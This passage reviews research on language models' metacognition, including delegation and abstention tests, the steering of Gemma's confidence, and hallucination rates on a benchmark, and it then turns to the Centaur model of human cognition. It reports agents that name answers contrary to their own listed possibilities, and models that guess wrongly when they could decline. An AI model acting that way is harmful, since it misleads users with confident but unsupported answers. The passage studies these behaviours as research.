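*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the opt-out test for models released between February 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 3 and GPT-5 without its thinking mode. Each model first took a baseline test of hard science questions and obscure factual ones. In the Delegate Game, the prompt then listed 50 other questions and showed which of them a teammate had got right. The model could answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, and its goal was to maximize the team's score.

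Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and its teammate has a 40% chance of getting any question right. If the model always answers or always delegates, the team gets about 40 right. If the model answers only the 40 it knows and delegates the other 60, the teammate gets about 24 of those right, for a total of about 64.

Ackerman used a partial correlation to measure how closely each model's decisions followed its baseline results after removing the influence of other variables, including the topic, the length of the question and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, which is useful because it reflects how difficult the model rates the question for people in general.

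Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets.

Whether an answer was right is only a rough guide to how sure the model was, because the model can guess correctly. Where possible, Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over the options. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision was nearly 0.5 for the best model, so entropy accounted for only just under a quarter of the variation that the other variables left unexplained.

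A question's apparent difficulty often predicted whether a model would delegate it at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Apparent difficulty could also be misleading, since several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on such questions in the baseline test. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate scored higher together than either would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

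A model could also succeed at this game without monitoring its own uncertainty. The word for "delegate" and the possible answers are all candidates for the model's next word, so "delegate" may be the most probable simply because no answer stands out. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model gave only its decision and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

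The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told, sometimes falsely, that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The prompt does not show the earlier answer, so the model has to predict that answer to avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman compared the game with a neutral version in which the earlier answer was "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it has made half of the possible improvement, (60 − 20)/(100 − 20). The best models achieved about half.

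A model could also change more answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers on both sets of multiple-choice questions in ways that none of these strategies could explain. These three models did not stand out in the same way in the Delegate Game, so knowing whether you can answer a question and knowing what you would answer seem to be different skills.

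### The abstention experiment

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) went further by changing a model's internal activity. They analysed GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a version of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. All the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

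In phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, adjusted to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

In phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. The researchers predicted these choices from its phase 1 confidence and from three rival explanations. The first was the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options in different positions. The second was how easily a search of Wikipedia found relevant text, and the third was the question's meaning and structure. Confidence had about ten times as much influence as any of the other three.

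In the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose, rather than dropping sharply at that threshold. Based on the reported slope, GPT-4o would abstain about 79% of the time at 50% confidence and still about 35% of the time at 90%.

When GPT-4o could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers than in phase 1, but also 337 fewer right ones. On the separate set of questions, its confidence had distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90. If that held here, skipping the 57% of questions it was least confident about would probably have left it right on more than 90% of the rest. Confidence was the best predictor of whether GPT-4o abstained, but the model used it inefficiently.

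The phase 2 prompt also urged caution. It told the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." The 77% threshold therefore partly reflects this wording and doesn't measure how cautious GPT-4o normally is. The experiment also doesn't show that the models would abstain without encouragement. But the warning was the same for every question, so it can't explain which ones GPT-4o skipped.

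### Changing Gemma's confidence

In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tried to raise and lower Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They recorded its internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between the groups did not come from accuracy. They then added or subtracted the average difference in activity between the two groups as the model processed 500 other questions.

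Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Of the questions it answered, it got 59.2% right with the strongest low-confidence push and 53.7% right with the strongest high-confidence push, as we would expect if higher confidence made it answer questions it would otherwise have skipped.

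This shows that something in the model's activity controls whether it abstains, but that may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference between the groups includes the model's tendency to choose "abstain". Adding that difference could change how often the model abstains without changing how sure it is of its answer.

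A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to confidence shifting from abstaining towards the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model used its confidence. But for the first figure, the analysis counted a fall in the probability of "abstain" as a shift in confidence. Because Gemma always picked the most probable option, such a fall is nearly the same as abstaining less. A direction taken from phase 1, where the models could not abstain, would give a cleaner test.

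In phase 4, the models were told in the prompt to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

The same prompt barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma always abstain when the threshold was 100%. So models can follow a rule about their own confidence, but whether they do depends heavily on how the rule is worded.

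### Introspection or answer strength

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. Philosophers use "privileged access" to mean knowledge of your own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you feel but other people have to infer from your behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds the condition that the system must represent its own processing, not just carry it out.

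A model could abstain without any representation of its own uncertainty. If none of the four answers has a high probability, the model may choose "abstain" simply because that option has the highest probability of the five. It would still be using information that someone who reads only the question doesn't have.

Kumaran and colleagues accept that most of their results fit this simpler account. Their main evidence that it is incomplete is the models' stated confidence. After phase 1, they showed each model its own answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet adding them improved predictions of when each of the four models would abstain. The researchers suggest that models evaluate their answers in a way that the answer probabilities don't fully capture.

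A separate evaluation is possible, but two imperfect measures of the same thing can also each improve a prediction. Two imprecise thermometers in one room will together predict when the heating comes on better than either does alone, although both measure the same temperature. Kumaran and colleagues say that their results do not uniquely establish a separate evaluation.

Other experiments compare a model's knowledge of itself with an outsider's. In one described by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar advantage without such training. Models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict the models' behaviour more than explanations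 from different models did, even stronger ones. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not write out reasoning that it could later consult.

These results are good evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders find hard to obtain, but weaker evidence that they get it through introspection. A model asked what it would do can work through the hypothetical situation with the same learned habits it would use in the real one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets such work as self-modelling that doesn't require awareness of how the model processes information.

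Sceptics have found cases in which the advantage disappears, including one involving sampling temperature. An earlier study had found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared models judging their own temperature with other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. The models judging themselves did no better, so they were probably relying on how strange the sentence looked.

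That result is weak evidence about confidence, because software applies the sampling temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, and the model may have no internal trace of the setting. A study of grammar is more relevant because it concerns probabilities that the model computes itself. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

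*Can LLMs Introspect?* found that, in the experiments it examined, a simple statistical method predicted the right reports as well as the models did, using only a numerical representation of the input text. If the same were true of abstention, a model might be able to abstain at the right times just by recognising questions that look difficult, which was also the objection to the rat experiment.

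Kumaran and colleagues have some evidence that models don't abstain just because a question looks hard. Their measure of a question's meaning and structure predicted abstention poorly, although it captured only 23% of the variation in that representation of the text. They also found that Gemma's internal activity contained almost no information about its confidence at the end of the question, before it had read the options. That information appeared only after Gemma had processed the possible answers, so its abstentions probably also depended on how strongly it favoured an answer. This is metacognitive control in the behavioural sense, but it doesn't require introspection in the stronger sense.

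### Knowing when to stop looking

An agent can often gather more evidence, which is more useful than abstaining. Sin, Feng and colleagues tested this in November 2026, in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, with three small open models that can read images: Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Qwen3.5-4B.

In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift one cup at a time before naming its answer. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, a guess between cups 2 and 4 has a 50% chance of being right, but lifting either one would show where the cylinder is.

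The researchers asked the agents to list the answers that were still possible before each action. They also prompted the agents to answer only when the evidence identified the answer. The program running the tasks could calculate which answers the evidence actually allowed, and so check whether an agent had enough evidence to answer.

Before any extra training, the agents often ignored both the instruction and their own notes. Depending on the model and the task, they answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had themselves listed several possible answers. Gemma 2 had similarly calculated which option to explore and then chosen another.

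Rewarding correct final answers did not solve the problem, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer. Sin and colleagues therefore scored each action against the evidence available at the time. When cups 2 and 4 were both still possible, lifting either one scored about 0 and naming either one scored about −7.4, even if the guess would have been right.

After this training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across three sets of tasks, two of which the agents had not seen in training. They did better mainly because they kept looking for longer, since their notes were not consistently more accurate and each step revealed about as much as before.

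When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking by scoring only its notes, not its actions, it did no better than the untrained version on the main set of tasks and worse on the other two. This is further evidence that better monitoring does not automatically produce better control, at least in models of this size.

These agents could look again but could not decline to answer, so this was not an opt-out test. There is little evidence from opt-out tests of reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch. The closest comparison is the agents that learned to avoid or seek out urns with unfamiliar marbles, but the researchers gave those agents a measure of uncertainty as an input. An opt-out test would have to show that an agent can find such a signal in its own activity. The objection to the rat experiment would also apply fully, because a trained agent learns from reward which kinds of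 item to skip. The experimenter would need to test the agent on new kinds of item.

### Guessing and abstaining in late 2026

The models in the abstention experiment are now old, but a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current ones guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

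The firm's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

It therefore measures the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. For a model that didn't answer 40 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers, and a rate of 4% would mean fewer than two.

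This is a large difference in willingness to guess, but a low rate doesn't show that a model knows which questions to skip. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The next lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows far less than the leading ones. To tell caution from good judgement, the firm would also need to know how often a model would have been right on the questions it skipped. The baseline tests by Ackerman and by Kumaran and colleagues were meant to measure this.

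A high hallucination rate can also come from sensible guesses. The benchmark's net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores questions the model declines, so a model should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If it answers ten questions with a 60% chance on each, on average it gets six right and four wrong and gains two points. All four failures are wrong answers rather than declined questions, so the hallucination rate on those ten questions is 100%.

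Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 at maximum effort, but it still guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, a rate close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score implies that it gets about 12% wrong.

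## What the behaviour shows about machine cognition

GPT-3's missing horizon effect, Gemma 2's greedy choices and GPT-4o's abstentions are facts about behaviour. Many researchers also want to know how these systems make their decisions. The usual argument has three premises:

1. In people, a certain pattern of choices on this task comes from process X.
2. The system shows the same pattern.
3. Systems that show the same pattern use the same process.

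The conclusion is that the system uses X. *Language models and psychological sciences* (2023) uses roughly this reasoning to infer from models' human-like performance on many tasks that they could explain cognitive processes. The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but any of them can be false.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

Construct validity is the evidence that a test's scores reflect the property researchers want to measure. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, stresses that this evidence supports a particular interpretation of the scores. The scores may mean something else for a different kind of test-taker, so researchers must revalidate a test designed for humans before using it on a language model.

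Lin describes a strict view on which a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists in the test-taker and changes in that property cause changes in the score. A model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but human anxiety involves a lasting self, a sense of time and a body that can be harmed, and researchers have not established that current language models have any of these.

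Memory tests have a similar problem. Psychologists read out a list of digits for a person to repeat, and most people manage about seven because their short-term memory is limited. A language model still has the whole list in its prompt, so the test mainly measures its ability to copy.

The objection is weaker for most of the concepts used in bandit experiments. Directed exploration, for example, can describe what an algorithm does as well as what a person does. But researchers still have to check that they are measuring it correctly. On the task with four drifting machines, the fitted bonus was strongly negative even for UCB, an algorithm designed to seek out uncertain options.

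How much evidence researchers need depends on what they want to claim. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks researchers to measure a model's behaviour reliably before describing it in psychological terms. Researchers who say that a model simulates people must also show that it matches data from a specific human population. To claim that it shares a human mental process, they need experiments that change the proposed mechanism inside the model.

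### Recalled answers and changed wording

One human-like answer doesn't establish that a model shows a human pattern. The model's training data may have included the question and its solution, as GPT-3's probably did for the card task. The answer may also depend on details that shouldn't matter.

Lin gives several examples of small changes to a test altering a model's results. GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as for saving more lives, but relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of them. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on one test of whether it could track a character's false belief, but 0% when the object in the story was on a box instead of in it. Across several studies, trivial changes such as extra spaces or different punctuation altered models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

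People's answers also change with wording, as framing effects show, so a model whose answers vary somewhat with wording could still hold a moral view. But prospect theory predicts the direction of a framing effect, while no theory of moral judgement predicts that brackets will reverse someone's preferences. If brackets do reverse a model's preferences, its original answers are poor evidence that it holds a moral view.

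Researchers can make it hard for a model to recall memorised answers by writing new versions of a task, as Li and colleagues did with the Iowa Gambling Task. But the model may still recall a method. For example, it could have read about the UCB algorithm and apply it to slot machines it has never seen. That would still be exploration, as it would be for a person who learned the algorithm from a textbook. It would only undermine the claim that the model explores the way people do without being taught.

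### Different processes with the same averages

Suppose ten players have to learn a rule. Each guesses right half the time until they discover it, and makes no mistakes after that. One player discovers it after the first trial, another after the second, and so on. After five trials, five players are always right and five are still guessing, so their average accuracy is 75%. If ten other players each start at 50% and improve by 5 percentage points per trial, their average is also 75% after five trials. The two averages match throughout, so only the individual records show that the first group learned suddenly and the second gradually.

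Something similar happened in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment, where models with roughly human averages mostly chose whatever had paid more in the last round.

Fitting cognitive models to each choice in order can reveal such differences, but it only ranks the explanations researchers thought to include. In the two-step task, planning seemed the natural explanation for the agents' switches until Ji-An and Mattar tested a simpler one.

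The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have asked for "severe tests", which a model would probably fail if it did not share the human process. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes their view that matching human accuracy at recognising images is remarkably weak evidence that a network recognises objects the way people do. Psychlab's visual search task was a more severe test, and on it UNREAL matched the human player's accuracy but not the human pattern of search times. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux* (2023), Love and Mok reply that Bowers and colleagues' approach risks replacing models that can recognise objects with toy models that pass a checklist of laboratory findings.

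Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see whether its choices change, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's abstentions. This can show that something inside the model helps produce the behaviour, which choices alone can't show. To show that people use the same process, researchers would need comparable experiments on people, such as the one in which Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce directed exploration.

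Whether two processes count as the same also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. A person and a program that both add a bonus for uncertainty follow the same rule, although one uses neurons and the other a computer chip. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* treats the similarity between a model and a mind as a matter of degree, because a model that matched a person in every detail would have to be another person. So anyone who claims that a model shares a human process should specify the level at which the two are supposed to match.

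### When failure under one prompt misleads

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because it failed one test. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A few words in the prompt changed models' regret on the horizon task. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose sharply when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

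A model's internal activity may also contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, gave the horizon task to the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters. Its predictions of what people would choose were close to chance, and its own choices showed neither of the human horizon effects. Binz and Schulz then trained a single extra layer to predict 60 people's choices from LLaMA's internal activity. The combined system predicted these choices better than a specialised model of exploration, and it showed both horizon effects when it did the task itself.

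LLaMA's activity therefore contained the information needed to imitate human exploration. This doesn't mean that LLaMA could already explore like a person, because the extra layer learned to use that information by training on human choices.

If a model still fails with several different prompts, time to reason and a clear summary of past results, it probably lacks the ability being tested or can rarely use it. But researchers can give too much help. When a program calculated the exploration scores for Qwen2.5-7B, the model only had to pick the best one, so its success did not show that it could work out where to explore.

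### Comparing models and people fairly

People in psychology experiments often get practice rounds, payment that depends on their results, and pictures or buttons instead of a page of text. Practice lets them correct a misunderstanding of the rules before the test. Payment gives them a reason to concentrate. An experimenter can tell a model that it will earn money, but this only changes the prompt. The equipment can also prevent mistakes. In the four-button game, the screen did not let people press blocked buttons.

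Other differences favour the model. It can usually reread every past payoff in its prompt, while a person has to remember them. Lin argues that researchers should show that a given score means the same thing for models and people before comparing their average scores.

Giving people the same text as the model would remove some of these differences. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that the largest comparison so far, which involved a model called Centaur, did not do this. One of its experiments was the Go/No-Go task, in which people must respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others. Centaur read a written account of each trial, without the time pressure that makes the task hard for people.

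### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset they assembled of human choices. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including bandit tasks, gambles and memory tests. Each written transcript in the dataset covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

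The researchers trained the model to predict each choice from everything before it in the transcript. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of the training. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and the specialised cognitive models scored 0.56, which corresponds to 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had a model to compare it with.

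The table also shows three tests on experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur clearly improved on Llama in every row, but it was not compared with the cognitive models on equal terms. The researchers gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adapt to each person's habits using the transcript. For the task with three options, they gave the cognitive model parameters fitted to the two-option horizon task, and it did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1.10. The logic questions came from a law school admission test, whose questions have five options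 each. If the questions used here also had five, giving every option the same probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a task, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play by itself. On the horizon task it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and showed a similar level of directed exploration. On the two-step task, some simulated players planned, some repeated rewarded choices and some did both, and the same mix is found in people. In another test, Centaur predicted people's decisions in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's decisions with only 35%.

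Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. For scans of people reading simple sentences, the improvement was tiny and not statistically significant in any single layer.

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" and describe turning it into a theory of the mind as the next step. Their institute, Helmholtz Munich, was less careful and titled its announcement *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. In *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, a 2025 New York Times article, the Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack described Centaur as the first model to do so many kinds of task like a human subject.

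### Whether Centaur uses the task

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict their next choice fairly well without understanding the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argued in 2025 that much of Centaur's advantage comes from these patterns. Centaur beat specialised models on some tasks even without the task description, and did worse than them on others when it was not given earlier choices.

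*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when the instructions were removed, and on two when everything except the choices was removed. It also beat them on all four when the instructions told it to always answer J, and the paper presents this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. But Centaur was trained to predict what a person did, and the transcript showed a person who was not always choosing J. A good predictor should ignore an instruction that the person was clearly not following. Centaur also did significantly better on all four tasks with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information in the original.

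Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They removed information step by step in 27 experiments and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

share kept = (ln k − new score) / (ln k − original score).

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing. The share is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance.

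Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage. When the researchers also replaced what people saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "some points", the figure fell to −12%. With only the choices and a minimal instruction, it was −26%. On average, these models relied heavily on the content of the experiments.

The negative shares suggest that the test exaggerates this reliance. Losing information shouldn't make a model worse than chance, because it could always give each option the same probability, so the strange wording probably confused the models too. Oh and Gobet also confirmed that choices alone were enough for good predictions on the two sequential tasks from the shortcut paper. The shortcut seems real on some tasks but can't explain the models' results in general. The original Centaur is much larger and was not tested this way, so it could rely on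 shortcuts more or less than these models do.

In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. The models' predictions hardly changed in a task with independent trials, where people picked the odd one out of three objects, but changed much more in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. We would expect this from a model that has learned when order matters, but the researchers had only one task of each kind.

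### What happens when Centaur plays alone

Suppose a person chooses machine A for 55 rounds and then switches to B for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts each choice will repeat the previous one gets 98 of the last 99 choices right. But a program that uses this rule to make its own choices, starting with A, never switches to B.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use this kind of example to explain why a model that predicts choices well may not behave like a person. They had Centaur play a game in which one machine paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the rates swapping after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, but it adapted less clearly to the swap when playing alone, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it predicted came from a simulated learner, not from people, so this is only indirect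 evidence of how closely Centaur resembles people.

The horizon task is a more direct test because it has human data. When Centaur played alone, Namazova and colleagues found neither a human-like horizon effect nor a human-like improvement over the six free choices. Binz and colleagues reported human-like exploration on the same task, but they measured total reward and a fitted bonus for information, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine. A player who always prefers unfamiliar machines could have a human-like bonus but no horizon effect. If that explains the different results, Centaur has learned how much people explore but not when they do it.

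Centaur also did badly on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. Players work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and adapt when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people did.

Centaur did better on other new tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger dataset, Psych-201, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks that Centaur had not seen, its extra training improved its predictions of human choices by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is evidence against the claim that Centaur only memorised its training experiments, but it is another result about prediction, so it doesn't settle how Centaur behaves when it plays alone. Model size also seems to matter. On 18 new experiments, only three of Oh and Gobet's 14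 trained models beat a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters that had no training on human choices.

The Psych-201 study compared ordinary language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training made them slightly worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, and the gap was larger in newer Qwen models. CogBench had linked training on human feedback with more human-like behaviour, but it mostly compared different models with each other, which is weaker evidence than comparing each model with its own earlier version. The Psych-201 result also means that experiments on chatbots may underestimate how closely the underlying models resemble people.

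### Prediction without explanation

Many critics think better predictions would not solve the main problem. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, lacks the basic limits of the human mind and would not explain cognition even if it behaved exactly like a person. O'Grady reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) that they found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits and could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond.

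The response time is weak evidence, because a model that only processes text has no direct experience of how long a reaction takes. The digits are better evidence, because Psych-101 includes memory experiments. Centaur was therefore trained on examples of human forgetting, but it did not show a human limit on this task.

Orr and colleagues add that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. For example, no serious theory is compatible with people remembering long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn this pattern if it were in the training data. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial player shows that it learned something specific to people. But its limits come from its training data, not from a built-in account of how people think.

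In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), the same group argues that Centaur does only one task, however many experiments it covers. It reads the start of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues. This usefully describes its training and explains why Centaur might ignore an instruction to the person in the story. But the argument relies on next-word prediction always being the same procedure. By similar reasoning, a person does only one task, which is turning sensations into movements. Centaur may use quite different internal processes for different experiments, and researchers would have to look inside it to find out.

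*LAPITHS* calls it an "ascription fallacy" to treat human-level behaviour as evidence of human-like mechanisms. The paper tested other language models that were given a description of the two-step task but were not trained on human choices. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and such models could also match human brain activity closely. So neither predicting choices nor matching brain activity is good evidence that Centaur's training gave it a human way of deciding.

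Binz accepts part of this criticism. When The New York Times asked him whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he said it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". But his team's paper shows how Centaur might help people develop one.

In the experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into an equation and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the equation did not. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. This improved the equation's score from 181.7 to 71.7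 on a measure where lower is better, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

The explanation is in the final equation, which anyone can read. Centaur showed where the earlier version could be improved. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour any theory could predict. For experiments like those in Psych-101, they found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could do this as well as their reproduction of Centaur. They consider the estimates unvalidated for other kinds of experiment.
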